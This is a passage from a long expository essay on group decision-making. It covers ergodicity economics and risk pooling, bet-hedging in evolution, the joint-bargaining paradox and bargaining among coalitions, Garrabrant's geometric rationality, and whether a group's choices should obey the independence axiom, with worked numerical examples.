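Biologists have long made a similar distinction between individual and shared risk. *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics* (Collins, 2024) turns the 50/40 bet into a choice about offspring. Cautious animals always have one offspring, while gamblers have an average of either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. If every gambler tosses its own coin, a large population of gamblers grows by about 5 percent per generation and soon far outnumbers the cautious type. The gamblers share nothing, but copies of the same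 gene are spread across both outcomes in every generation. Gamblers are still at risk when there are few of them. When Collins started with a single gambler, the type failed to spread in 70 percent of 10,000 simulations.

If one toss decides the outcome for all gamblers in a generation, as a drought might, their numbers typically fall by 5 percent per generation and the cautious type comes to outnumber them. Each animal faces the same odds whether the toss is shared or its own. The economist Arthur Robson argued in 1996 that natural selection should therefore make animals more averse to shared risks than to individual ones.

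Under shared risk, a type can do better by bet-hedging, or accepting fewer offspring on average in return for less variation between generations. Collins borrows an example about imaginary animals called tribbles. Sun, which comes in 75 percent of generations, kills the young on the plateau, and rain kills the young in the valley. Breeding only in the valley gives the most offspring on average, but the first rainy generation wipes the tribbles out. The population grows fastest if 75 percent breed in the valley and 25 percent on the plateau, just as a Kelly bettor would divide money between sun and rain.

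The biologist Alan Grafen argues that selection favours a larger share of the next generation, rather than a larger number of young. This would explain why some tribbles choose the plateau, even though their young will probably die there. Suppose there are N tribbles, with 75 percent in the valley and 25 percent on the plateau. When the sun shines, each valley parent's young make up 1/(0.75N) of the survivors. This happens in 75 percent of generations, so the parent's average share is 1/N. When it rains, in the other 25 percent, each plateau parent's share is 1/(0.25N), which also averages 1/N. At these proportions, no tribble can increase its average share by moving.

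### Why the lucky partner might leave

Unlike the tribbles, people who share a pot are tempted to leave it when they are ahead. Suppose Ana and Ben start with $100 each. After one round of the 50/40 bet, Ana has $150 and Ben has $60. If they share, each gets $105. If Ana leaves with her $150 and keeps betting, her expected wealth at every later date is 43 percent higher than if she had shared.

Peters and Adamou answer that Ana would soon regret it. After eight more rounds, four of them wins, she would have about $98, while a typical member of a pair would have about $103. But this assumes that she has to keep betting. She could also stop and keep the $150, which a typical member of a pair would never reach, since the pot shrinks slightly each round. The organisms in the model have no such choice, because a mutation hard-wires them to share.

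Yaari and Solomon considered what happens when a player defects. In their main example, a player's wealth either doubles or falls by two-thirds, so a pot needs at least three players to grow. In a group of exactly three, a defector ruins everyone, including, in the end, the defector. In a larger group, one defector slows growth to about the rate of a group with one fewer member. That rate may still be positive, so their argument relies on competition with other groups without defectors. They concede that this sounds like group selection, the theory that traits can spread because they help whole groups.

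*Stable cooperation emerges in stochastic multiplicative growth* (Fant, Mazzarisi and colleagues, 2022) shows how cooperation can emerge without competing groups. In its model, two agents each choose a fixed proportion of their wealth to share per unit of time, and each wants the highest growth rate for itself. If one shares at any rate above zero, the other does best by sharing at a higher rate, so they end up sharing everything. Giving diversifies the giver's investments, because the money grows with the partner's luck and some of it comes back. If the partner shares nothing, none of it comes back and giving is a pure loss.

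Positive correlation between the agents' luck reduces the benefit but doesn't change this result. If sharing is costly, or if good and bad luck come in long runs, the agents settle on sharing only part of their wealth. A short horizon reduces sharing more, because gifts don't have time to benefit the giver. In simulated populations that initially shared an average of 60 percent, individuals with 20 rounds before reproducing evolved to share almost nothing, while those with 2,000 rounds evolved to share almost everything.

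Two models describe other ways sharing can last. In *Discontinuous Wealth-Gradient Transition Driving Cooperation* (2026), what two players can gain from an interaction depends on the wealth of the poorer one. Frequent cooperators become richer than frequent defectors and so play for higher stakes, which can outweigh the immediate advantage of defecting. *Diffusion-Induced Stabilization of Nonreciprocal Wealth Dynamics* (2026) considers economies that share wealth with their neighbours and also influence one another at random, and examines when an equal distribution survives small disturbances. If the random influences are negatively correlated, equality can be stable without central redistribution. It is most stable with moderate local sharing, and very strong sharing brings it back to the edge of instability.

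Fant and colleagues give the best reason for a self-interested member to stay in the pool, but they assume that agents already want to maximise long-run growth and commit to a sharing rate in advance. A member with Samuelson's attitude to risk, or one who can change the rate after a lucky round, may still prefer to leave.

### The dispute over ergodicity economics

Peters and Adamou's model is part of a research programme they call ergodicity economics. A process is ergodic if its average over time equals its average across all possible outcomes. Wealth under the 50/40 bet isn't ergodic, because the average across outcomes rises while almost every individual's wealth falls. Supporters of the programme think people maximise growth over time, and that economists went wrong by averaging over possible outcomes instead. According to *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018),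 someone who maximises expected utility is certain to lose utility over time unless their utility function fits the way their wealth changes. The right function is the logarithm of wealth for bets that multiply wealth, and wealth itself for bets of fixed dollar amounts.

Samuelson's objection applies to this part of the programme. Expected utility theory doesn't require the two kinds of average to be equal, and it is compatible with either accepting or refusing the 50/40 bet. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) criticise Peters in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, published in *Nature Physics*, and Collins thinks they deal well with the programme's claims about economics. In *Self-fulfilling prophecies, quasi-non-ergodicity and wealth inequality*, Bouchaud and Farmer reject some of Peters's critique but argue that failures of ergodicity help to explain why wealth is so unequal.

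The advice on fixed-dollar bets also sets aside the risk of ruin. If heads always adds $50 and tails always takes $40, wealth rises by an average of $5 per toss, so a growth maximiser who isn't worried about ruin should accept the bet. Collins simulated 10,000 people who each started with $100 and made 100 tosses. Most finished well ahead, but 54 percent fell below zero at some point, when a real gambler might have had to stop.

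Peters also argues that mainstream economics undervalues cooperation, because expected wealth already grows as fast as the wealth of an infinitely large cooperative. This argument holds for someone who cares only about expected money. But someone with a square-root utility function would narrowly refuse a single toss of the 50/40 bet alone and accept it if they pooled the results with one partner. Risk aversion is therefore enough to explain why people pool their risks, without any appeal to the long run. Collins says the argument about cooperation is in some ways the insurance problem in another form.

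In reply, supporters can point to an experiment by Skjold and colleagues (2024), reported by Collins, in which people chose between gambles in two sessions. The outcomes multiplied their experimental wealth in the first session and added or subtracted fixed amounts in the second. The researchers measured risk aversion on a scale where 0 means caring only about expected money and 1 means having logarithmic utility. Ergodicity economics, unlike expected utility theory, predicts 1 in the first session and 0 in the second. The central estimates were about 1 and 0.1.

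Collins calls this a strong result but has several reservations. Participants learned the outcomes from abstract images instead of numbers, and their pay depended on how they did compared with others. They also seem to have treated the experiment as separate from the rest of their finances, whereas someone who wanted to maximise the growth of their wealth would have counted all of it. The experiment is evidence about how individuals respond to different kinds of bets, but it didn't test whether people who share a pot should aim for its fastest growth.

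### A member who has to choose alone

*Agents which are EU-maximizing as a group are not EU-maximizing individually* describes traders who pool their returns and want to maximise the expected logarithm of the total, but who choose their trades without consulting each other. They all follow the same rule, and the outcomes of their trades are independent. The essay shows that the choices they make under this rule can violate the independence axiom.

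We can see this with Ana, Ben and the 50/40 bet. If both keep their money, the pot's growth is 0, and if both bet, it is −0.0019. The rule should therefore tell them to keep it. Now suppose that each first tosses a separate fair coin. If it lands heads, that person's money doubles, and if it lands tails, they get whatever the rule selects. The expected change in the log of the pot is then:

| First tosses | Probability | Rule: keep | Rule: bet |
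|---|---|---|---|
| Both double | ¼ | 0.6931 | 0.6931 |
| One doubles | ½ | 0.4055 | 0.4110 |
| Neither doubles | ¼ | 0 | −0.0019 |
| Average | | 0.3760 | 0.3783 |

The rule should now favour betting. The same one-half chance of doubling has been mixed into both options, so by the independence axiom the preference should not have changed.

The reversal comes from the middle row. If Ben's money has doubled to $200, Ana's $100 is only a third of the pot, a small enough share that betting it is better than keeping it. If neither has doubled, betting is slightly worse than keeping, but the loss is much smaller than the gain in the middle row. Ana doesn't know which situation she is in, so she has to make the same choice in both.

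The pair's preferences about the pot still satisfy the axiom, since they maximise the expected value of its logarithm. Ana's choices would satisfy it too if Ben's plans were fixed. The violation arises because changing the rule changes what both people do, and a separate toss decides each person's outcome. If a single toss decided whether both people's money doubled, the middle row would disappear and keeping would again be better, by 0.3466 to 0.3456. The violation is therefore different from the one in the dispute over whether a group's own preferences should obey the axiom.

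As the group grows, each member's share of the pot shrinks, and the rule comes closer to maximising expected money. But in any finite group, it still forbids every bet that could leave a member with nothing, because all the members might lose at once. If ten people each take an independent bet with a 1 percent chance of losing everything, the chance that they all lose everything is one in 10²⁰. The rule still rejects the bet, however much the winners would get, because the logarithm of an empty pot is minus infinity.

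## Whether it matters who counts as one bargainer

A larger group that pools its money can spread its risk over more independent coin flips, so it can accept bets that a smaller group should refuse. A merger can also leave everyone's options and wishes unchanged, and the group's choice may still depend on how much weight the merged agent gets. For example, Ben takes a trip with Ana and her two sisters, who share Ana's tastes. If the group adds utilities and counts the sisters as three agents, the beach wins with 30, against 23 for the city and 10 for the mountains. If one sister speaks for all three and counts as one agent, the city wins with 11, as it did when Ana and Ben travelled alone. If she has a weight of 3, the beach wins again.

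### The merging test

The sisters' case suggests a test for partition-robustness. We replace some members with one agent that has their combined objective and weight, and see whether the decision changes.

A weighted sum passes. Suppose members 1 and 2 merge and member 3 stays separate. The pair's weight is w₁ + w₂, and its objective is the weighted average

U = (w₁u₁ + w₂u₂)/(w₁ + w₂).

Multiplying U by the pair's weight gives back w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, so the group's total is the same as before for every option.

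A weighted product passes too. The pair's objective is now a weighted geometric mean,

U = (u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂)^(1/(w₁ + w₂)),

and raising it to the power w₁ + w₂ gives back u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂. A group that maximises the lowest utility doesn't need weights at all, because the minimum of min(u₁, u₂) and u₃ is simply the lowest of the three. Kelly bettors in a fair market pass a similar test, with money as the weight.

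Under majority rule, the result can depend on whether people vote individually or as groups. The nine residents rejected the playground when they voted individually, but if each street casts three votes for its majority view, the playground wins by six to three. Giving each street the combined weight of its residents doesn't prevent this, because a street that splits two to one casts the same three votes as a unanimous street.

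The product passes only if the merged agent calculates each member's expected utility before multiplying. Suppose Ana and Ben merge and can toss a fair coin for a prize worth 1 to whoever wins it. Each has an expected utility of ½, so the product is ¼. If the merged agent instead multiplied their utilities for each result of the toss and then averaged, it would get zero, because one of them always gets nothing. The merged agent therefore has to keep track of each member's expected utility, so it is not an ordinary maximiser of expected utility.

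### Why passing doesn't single out the logarithm

Sums, products and minimums are not the only rules that pass. In 1930, the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo independently worked out which kinds of average survive merging. They considered averages that vary continuously, rise whenever any of the numbers rises, ignore the order of the numbers, and equal x when every number is x. They also required that the average stay the same if we replace some of the numbers with copies of their own average. This is the merging test for members of equal weight, since two copies of one number act like one agent with a weight of 2. Every average that meets these conditions has the form

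f⁻¹([f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)]/n),

where f is a continuous, increasing function. In other words, we transform the numbers, take an ordinary average and transform back. If f(x) = x, this is the ordinary average, and if f is the logarithm, it is the geometric mean. If f is the square root, it ranks options as a prioritarian who adds up square roots of well-being would. (The minimum falls outside the theorem, because raising a number that isn't the lowest leaves it unchanged.)

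Partition-robustness alone therefore gives us no reason to prefer the logarithm to any other f. The logarithm stands out because rescaling one person's utilities doesn't change the group's choice. Suppose one option gives Ana a utility of 1 and Ben 9, and another gives each of them 4. A group that adds square roots is indifferent, since both totals are 4. If we multiply Ben's numbers by 4, the totals become 7 and 6, and the group now prefers the first option although nobody's preferences have changed. A group that multiplies utilities, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms, chooses the second option either way. With the original numbers, a group that maximises the lowest utility also chooses the second option, but it would choose the first if we multiplied Ana's numbers by 10.

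Multiplying agents' utilities doesn't require a common unit, but it does require deciding how much weight a merged agent gets. If there is a common unit, the objective can be made independent of how agents are grouped into bargainers without multiplying their utilities.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that people can weaken their position by bargaining together, though we might expect them to strengthen it. Vidal-Puga (2005) starts from this observation in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*.

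Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara can split a dollar if all three agree, and get nothing otherwise. Each values money in proportion to its amount. The Nash solution gives them a third each. If Ana and Ben merge and send one negotiator, whom Cara treats as her equal, each side gets half the dollar. Ana and Ben then get a quarter each, while Cara's share rises from a third to a half.

The paradox arises because merging halves the pair's weight. The merging test instead gives the merged agent a weight of 2, so the pair's share x would maximise x²(1 − x), which peaks at two-thirds, and everyone would again have a third. The paradox is therefore consistent with the finding that products pass the test.

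*Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox* (Chae and Heidhues, 2001), published in 2004 as *A Group Bargaining Solution*, proposes a general rule for bargaining between groups. *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) gives the formula. The rule raises each person's gain to the power 1/c, where c is the size of that person's group, and chooses the agreement that maximizes the product of the results. The exponents within each group add up to 1, so every group has the same weight, whatever its size.

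Chae and Heidhues derive the rule by adding an assumption about groups whose members are all alike: each member should get what they would get if they bargained as the group's representative. If Ana represents herself and Ben, she has to win two cents for every cent she keeps, so when her share is x, Cara's is 1 − 2x. The product x(1 − 2x) is largest at x = ¼. Having to win twice as much doesn't help Ana, because under scale invariance it is only a change of unit. Scale invariance prevents exaggerated utilities from changing the outcome, but it also prevents a negotiator from winning a larger total by representing more people.

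Actual bargaining can produce the same result. In one procedure that Bergantiños and colleagues analyse, a lottery picks a group, with equal chances for each group, and then picks a member of that group to propose a division. The division takes effect only if everyone else accepts it. If someone refuses, there is a small chance that the talks end for good, and otherwise the lottery starts again. As the chance of the talks ending shrinks towards zero, the expected result approaches the division given by the Chae–Heidhues rule. In the example, Cara has a one-half chance of being picked to propose, and Ana and Ben have a quarter each. These chances equal their shares of the dollar.

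Chae and Heidhues's explanation, as Vidal-Puga reports it, is that people who merge exchange several "rights to talk" for one. Vidal-Puga treats the right to talk as the right to make a proposal. In a modified procedure, each group's chance of having its proposal chosen is proportional to its size, so people keep their rights when they merge.

### How much power a group should have

Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, find a family of solutions that satisfy a consistency axiom and a few requirements of invariance and monotonicity. In each solution, the bargaining power of a group with c members is proportional to c^α, for some constant α ≥ 0. If Ana and Ben merge, their power relative to Cara's is 2^α to 1, which divides the dollar as follows.

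| α | Ana and Ben together | Ana and Ben each | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 cents | 25 cents | 50 cents |
| ½ | 59 cents | 29 cents | 41 cents |
| 1 | 67 cents | 33 cents | 33 cents |
| 2 | 80 cents | 40 cents | 20 cents |

The pair loses money by merging if α is below 1 and gains money if α is above 1. A merged group has the same total power that its members had separately only if α = 1, so only that value passes the merging test.

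Groups have equal power when α = 0, while α = 1 gives each group power in proportion to its size, so that people count equally. The difference grows with the size of the groups. If one person divides a dollar with a group of 99, α = 0 gives that person 50 cents and everyone else about half a cent, while α = 1 gives each of the hundred people one cent. When α = 0, a group can also gain by splitting. Two equal groups get half the dollar each, but if one of them splits into two recognised bargainers, they get two-thirds between them. Whoever decides which groups to recognise therefore has great influence over the result.

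Giving groups equal power is easier to defend if nobody can change the groups. Bergantiños and colleagues give the example of countries negotiating over greenhouse gas emissions, where each country is a coalition of local governments that can't leave it. Since the members can't choose whether to merge, it matters less that merging would be a mistake. But this defence concerns incentives, and a citizen of a large country could still ask why each of its members should get less.

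Setting α to 1 removes the reward for splitting but makes power depend on a headcount, which groups can inflate. Suppose a deal worth $1 requires only Ana and Ben, who would get 50 cents each. Cara, who contributes nothing, joins Ben's side. Under Vidal-Puga's formula, which gives a group power in proportion to its size, Ana's share falls to 33 cents, Ben's rises to 58 cents and Cara gets 8 cents. Vidal-Puga defends this kind of result, arguing that someone with nothing to contribute may still bring bargaining power. That may be accurate as a description of bargaining, but a joint objective with this property would reward people for recruiting allies who contribute nothing, or for making copies of themselves if they could.

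### When merging pays

In the dollar example, nobody can get anything unless everyone agrees. Chae and Heidhues found that merging can be profitable when agents can get something without everyone's agreement. Vidal-Puga's main example, which comes from Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis, illustrates this. Suppose Ana and Ben can each earn 1 alone, and Cara can earn about 2.69 alone. Cara and either one of the others can earn about 3.88 together, and all three can earn about 5.19. Ana and Ben can earn 2.5 together if they have full information about each other's circumstances, but only 2 if each has private information.

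| What each member of the pair gets | Separately | Merged, with one right to talk | Merged, with two rights to talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Private information | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.17 |

With full information, the merged pair can earn 2.5 without Cara. That and Cara's 2.69 add up to what all three can earn together, so there is nothing left to bargain over and the number of proposals doesn't matter. The pair gains from merging because it secures the 2.5. With private information, the pair can earn only 2 without Cara, and a deal with her creates another 0.5. With one right to talk, the pair gets half of this, and each member is slightly worse off than before the merger. With two, it gets two-thirds, and each member is better off. The journal version, Vidal-Puga (2012), shows that two rights are enough to remove the paradox in every convex game, where a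 person adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one.

Merging can also benefit people because it changes their attitudes to risk. In *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, Imai argues that a coalition doesn't have to act as one player. If its members can sign any binding contract, they can always agree to keep bargaining separately, so it is odd to assume that merging must hurt them. In Imai's example, three people divide a dollar. One has utility proportional to the amount received, and the other two are more risk-averse, with square-root utility. The Nash solution gives the first person half the dollar and the other two a quarter each. If the risk-averse pair send a single representative who is as risk-averse as they are, they get only a third between them instead of half.

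But suppose the cautious pair sign a contract that gives one of them 0.6 times the square of whatever they win together. That person's utility is the square root of this amount, so it is now proportional to the pair's winnings, and the person bargains as boldly as someone with no fear of risk. The partner accepts any offer that this person accepts. In Imai's model, in which all three keep an equal chance of making proposals, the pair then wins two-thirds of the dollar. The bold member gets about 27 cents and the partner gets 40. Merging helps both of them here, because the contract changes how they bargain, and each would have had only 25 cents separately.

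Joining together can also help people who face different opponents, for a more ordinary reason. Chae and Heidhues, in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, consider two cable companies in different cities, each negotiating with its own local broadcaster. An alliance makes a breakdown of talks in one city less frightening, because the companies still have the income from the other city and they split the loss. Chae and Heidhues assume that the alliance will pay as much to avoid a small chance of a breakdown as its members would pay in total.

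Suppose each city has a dollar to divide, the cable companies have square-root utility, and the broadcasters care only about expected money. Each company gets 33 cents if it bargains alone and 46 cents in an alliance. With this utility function, the whole gain comes from having income to fall back on, whereas with exponential utility it would all come from sharing the loss. Chae and Heidhues (2003), in *Buyers' Alliances for Bargaining Power*, offer the argument as one reason small firms form buying cooperatives, such as Edeka in Germany, which coordinates supplies for about 5,000 mostly small retailers. Small owners often have much of their wealth in their own business, so they plausibly bargain cautiously.

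These gains come from new earnings, new contracts or a better fallback, which the members would not get by only combining their objectives and weights. A joint objective should respond to such changes, and the merging test only rules out responding to relabelling.

### Zero points for groups

Even with the right weights, merging can change the result if groups have zero points of their own. Suppose societies B and C have two members each and can divide 12 units between them. Each society splits its share equally among its members, and a person's utility is the number of units they have. Without a deal, each member of B has 2 units and each member of C has none.

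If all four people bargain from those points, B's total b maximises

(b/2 − 2)² × ((12 − b)/2)²,

and B gets 8 units.

Now suppose the two societies bargain as agents. Each measures its success by the product of its members' utilities, counted from nothing, and takes the product it would have without a deal as its zero point. For B, that product is 2 × 2 = 4. The societies therefore maximise

(b²/4 − 4) × (12 − b)²/4.

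At the maximum, b² − 6b − 8 = 0, so b = 3 + √17, or about 7.12. B's members lose almost one unit by bargaining as a society instead of as individuals. If every zero point is receiving nothing, both methods maximise b² × (12 − b)², so B gets 6 units either way.

The mismatch comes from the order of two operations. When individuals bargain, we subtract each person's fallback and then multiply, which gives (u₁ − 2)(u₂ − 2) for B's members, whereas when societies bargain, we multiply first and then subtract, which gives u₁u₂ − 4. Both expressions are zero at the fallback, but if each member of B has 3 units, the first is 1 and the second is 5. Near the agreement, an extra unit for B raises the second expression by a smaller percentage than the first, so B has less of a claim to that unit when societies bargain.

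Letting each society measure its success by the geometric mean of its members' utilities, with a weight of 2, would repair this only because B's members are alike. B's measure would be b/2 and its zero point would be 2, so the result would again be 8 units. Suppose instead that without a deal one member of B would have 4 units and the other nothing. Their geometric mean would be zero, so the societies would split the 12 units evenly. The member who would have had 4 units without a deal would get only 3, which could never happen if the four people bargained as individuals. A single number for the society doesn't show what each member would have without a deal, so bargaining over that number can't guarantee each member at least that much.

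In December 2025, the online essay that explains Garrabrant's geometric rationality reached the same conclusion with algebra. Multiplying out the societies' product gives extra terms that would vanish only if the societies' fallback scores were zero. The essay treats this as a setback for Garrabrant's hope that groups of any size can combine by the same rule, without the result depending on how people form coalitions. It also suggests that the extra terms may represent something real, since residents sometimes want to be represented as a neighbourhood, and an institution can make it easier for its members to negotiate. That could justify a society-level zero point if the society would act as one when talks fail. If the society is only a label for four people, the zero points should stay with the individuals.

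### Where adding ends and multiplying begins

Passing the merging test also requires using the same operation at every level. Nash's theory doesn't quite do this, because it averages utility over possible outcomes within a person but multiplies utilities between people. Garrabrant calls the line between the two operations the AM-GM boundary, after the arithmetic and geometric means. Inside the boundary, one part may exploit another, meaning that the agent maximises its total regardless of which parts receive anything, while outside it everyone has a claim to a share.

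Changing who counts as one bargainer can change who gets what. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara divide 12 units, each worth 2 to Ben and 1 to Ana or Cara. People who count as one bargainer add their utilities and combine their weights, and the group multiplies utilities across bargainers.

| People inside one agent | Ana's units | Ben's units | Cara's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ana and Ben | 0 | 8 | 4 |
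| Ben and Cara | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 12 | 0 |

When Ana and Ben form one agent, that agent maximises its total by giving everything it wins to Ben. Cara still gets her 4 units, so only Ana loses from the merger. If the merged agent had a weight of only 1, Ben and Cara would get 6 units each. Where we draw the boundary between agents determines whose utilities need a common unit and who may lose out to whom.

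Garrabrant sees dangers in drawing the boundary too wide. One is the utility monster, which takes everything if the whole world counts as a single agent. Another concerns learning. Suppose one of a learner's hypotheses about its surroundings falsely implies that wolves will eat it if it takes a certain path. If the learner averages over all its hypotheses and thinks the wolves are likely enough, it will never take the path and never discover that there are no wolves.

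The learner can avoid this by averaging within each hypothesis to find the best action and multiplying between hypotheses. It then takes each action with a probability equal to the total probability of the hypotheses that recommend it, a method called Thompson sampling. It will sometimes take the path and survive, which lowers the probability of the false hypothesis. Garrabrant argues that if the true hypothesis starts with some probability, the learner's chance of acting correctly approaches 100 percent.

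A boundary can also be too narrow. Suppose an agent has ten parts that each want a different thing, such as dollars, bananas or pearls, and each action provides only one of these things. Maximising the product of the parts' utilities gives each action a probability of one in ten, so the agent never concentrates on any one thing. Garrabrant warns that if the clusters within which utilities are added are too small, an agent may choose actions in proportion to their utilities and never maximise.

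The essay on geometric rationality would prefer a theory that needs no boundary around a single bargainer and multiplies utilities at every level, but it finds no fully satisfactory way to build one. It also considers one possible reason why exploitation might be more acceptable within a person than between people, which is that the parts of a mind normally survive together, and this limits how badly any of them can do. But the essay notes that some parts care about some things more than survival, and shared survival would be little comfort to them.

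Garrabrant thinks the place of the boundary depends on context, and he doesn't propose a formula for it. He is happy for his own parts to exploit each other in some situations but not in others, and he thinks the same is true of his family, his country and his species. He also sees an unresolved question about personal autonomy. He aims to provide a language for these choices. He compares the boundary to the circle of moral concern, which people often hope to widen, and thinks we might eventually want a large circle of exploitation too. But he suggests we might want to keep it small for now, while we are still exploring and learning.

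## Whether a group should obey the independence axiom

Under the independence axiom, mixing each of two options with the same chance of a third shouldn't change which one the group prefers. Harsanyi's theorem assumes this axiom, but multiplying utilities violates it. Garrabrant thinks groups can do without the axiom, and uses a story about a married couple deciding where to live to argue for this.

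### A couple chooses a city

Suppose the couple is Ana and Ben. Ana wants to live in Atlanta and Ben in Boston, but Ben has also applied for a job in California, which he would prefer to Boston.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose first that Ben has no chance of getting the job. Choosing either city for certain gives a product of zero, because one of them gets nothing, but a lottery does better. If they move to Atlanta with probability q, Ana's expected utility is 0.3q and Ben's is 0.5(1 − q). The product, 0.15q(1 − q), is largest at q = ½, so they toss a fair coin.

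Now suppose there is an even chance that Ben gets the job and they move to California. They have to choose the probability q of moving to Atlanta if he doesn't get it. Ana's expected utility is 0.15q and Ben's is 0.5 + 0.25(1 − q). The product of these rises until q reaches 1, so without the job they will move to Atlanta for certain.

| If there is no job | Product, job impossible | Product, even chance of job | Sum, job impossible | Sum, even chance of job |
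|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Coin toss | 0.0375 | 0.0469 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Atlanta | 0 | 0.0750 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

The couple prefers the toss to Atlanta, but reverses this preference when we mix each option with the same chance of California. A couple that adds utilities picks Boston in both cases, because the chance of California halves the differences between the rows and adds 0.5 to each row.

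The product behaves differently because it depends on proportional changes. Replacing the toss with Atlanta always doubles Ana's expected utility. It reduces Ben's to zero when the job is impossible, but lowers it by only a fifth when he has an even chance of the job. The probability the couple would give Atlanta rises gradually with Ben's chance of the job. It is 75 percent when his chance is 20 percent, and they would choose Atlanta outright once his chance reaches one third.

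Harsanyi's theorem does not apply to this couple, because it assumes that the group's preferences obey the independence axiom, and theirs don't. No choice of weights would make a weighted sum favour the toss over both cities, since the toss always scores the average of the two. Members of a pool who choose alone can also break the axiom, but in that case the group's own preferences obeyed it.

The couple could satisfy the axiom by taking the logarithm of each person's utility in every outcome before averaging. But they would then refuse to exchange a certain utility of 4 for Ana for an even chance of 8 or 1.5, although the gamble would raise her expected utility to 4.75 and affect nobody else. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, describes this as a standard objection to adjusting utilities within each outcome before averaging, because doing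 so can worsen everyone's expectations, which the Pareto condition forbids.

### Fair chances

Garrabrant defends the couple's reversal as fair. In his version, the job has an 80 percent chance of coming through. If the job were impossible, the couple would choose Boston, because Ben's preference is stronger than Ana's. But since Ben already does so well across the possible futures, they let Ana have her way if the job falls through.

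Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used the fairness of lotteries against Harsanyi. Suppose a government has one indivisible good to give to one of two people with equal claims, and is indifferent about which of them gets it. By the independence axiom, it must also be indifferent between giving the good to the first person and tossing a coin. Diamond objected that the toss is better because it gives both people a fair chance. The Pareto condition doesn't rank the two options, since the toss is worse for the first person and better for the second.

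Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, cite an 1841 case in which a seaman, Holmes, helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck. The judge at his trial said the crew should have drawn lots, because lots guard against partiality. A utilitarian can accept that reason without valuing equal chances in themselves, so approval of lotteries in practice is only weak evidence against the axiom.

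Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975 by asking why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If one person gets the good because of an accident of birth, a lottery has already taken place. Epstein and Segal agree that an artificial lottery is no better than a natural one, but they think that some lottery is better than none. Once nature has given everyone an equal chance, another lottery adds nothing and may even be unfair.

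Epstein and Segal illustrate this with organ transplants that carry no risk or cost. When someone's organ fails, society could accept the bad luck or pick a random person and force the two to swap organs. They point out that a society that adds utilities would be indifferent between the two options. A society that values fair chances can say that the patient already had an equal chance, and that a forced swap would make things worse.

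Epstein and Segal also propose a replacement for the independence axiom. They keep the Pareto condition and add two requirements. If the group is indifferent between two options, a lottery that gives the first a 30 percent chance and the second a 70 percent chance must be as good as one with the chances swapped, and likewise for other probabilities. If the members also disagree about which option is better, a fair coin toss between the two must be better than either. The group must then maximise a quadratic function of the members' utilities, built from the utilities themselves, their squares and the products of pairs of them.

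The plain product is such a function for two people but not for three. Suppose one option gives three people utilities of 1, 1 and 4, and another gives them 2, 2 and 1. Both products are 4. A lottery with a 25 percent chance of the first option and a 75 percent chance of the second gives everyone an expected utility of 1.75, for a product of 5.36. Swapping the two chances lowers the product to 5.08. Diamond's objection is therefore a reason not to add utilities, but it leaves open many alternatives besides multiplying them.

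### A group that changes its mind

A group that breaks the axiom may be easy to exploit. Suppose Ana and Ben plan to toss a coin if the job falls through. A trader offers to change the plan to Atlanta for a small fee, and they accept because this raises the product from 0.047 to 0.075. If the job does fall through, Atlanta now has a product of zero and a toss has 0.0375, so they pay a second fee to go back to the toss. They end up with their original plan, minus two fees. If Ben gets the job instead, they have still paid the first fee, for a change to a plan they never use.

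The couple can get into trouble even without a trader. After the coin lands, they face one city for certain, so the product is zero again. If they start afresh at every moment, they will want to toss again each time and will never move.

Gustafsson shows that such a group can make choices that are worse for everyone. His targets are prioritarians who adjust each person's expected well-being, rather than their final well-being, before adding. If the adjustment is a logarithm, this is the same as multiplying expectations, so the argument applies to the product too. In a version with simple numbers, a fair coin decides which of two choices Ana and Ben face:

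| Coin | Equal option | Unequal option |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 10 each | Ana 15, Ben 6 |
| Tails | 10 each | Ana 6, Ben 15 |

Whichever way the coin lands, the equal option has a product of 100 and the unequal one has a product of 90, so the group takes the equal option and each person expects 10. If the group always took the unequal option, each person would expect 10.5. A group that adds utilities always takes the unequal option, because it prefers a total of 21 to a total of 20.

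Members can also disagree about when to decide. If the couple settles the matter before hearing about the job, Ana's expected utility is 0.15 and Ben's is 0.5. If they wait and toss a coin when the job falls through, hers is 0.075 and his is 0.625, so Ben has a reason to delay. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) proves that only utilitarian rules satisfy both Pareto optimality and a linearity condition, which makes the timing irrelevant. He also proves that only utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy Pareto optimality, contraction independence and a concavity condition, which is weaker than linearity and roughly says that nobody loses when the group plans early. Nash's solution satisfies the first two of these conditions, so it must fail the third, as it does when Ben loses from early planning.

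### Keeping to the plan

Garrabrant thinks the couple should refuse the trader's second offer. They chose a policy for all the possible futures, and Atlanta is still the right choice under it, because Ben had his chance of California. He calls this being updateless, which means that the couple still takes into account the possible futures that didn't happen. He would extend this to a couple who had never discussed Atlanta and Boston before the job fell through. They can ask what they would have agreed to beforehand, and do that.

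Epstein and Segal show how to include such a commitment in the joint objective. In their example, two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. The health is worth 10 to either person, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. If the group maximises the product of expected utilities, it tosses a coin for the health and gives each person one unit of money.

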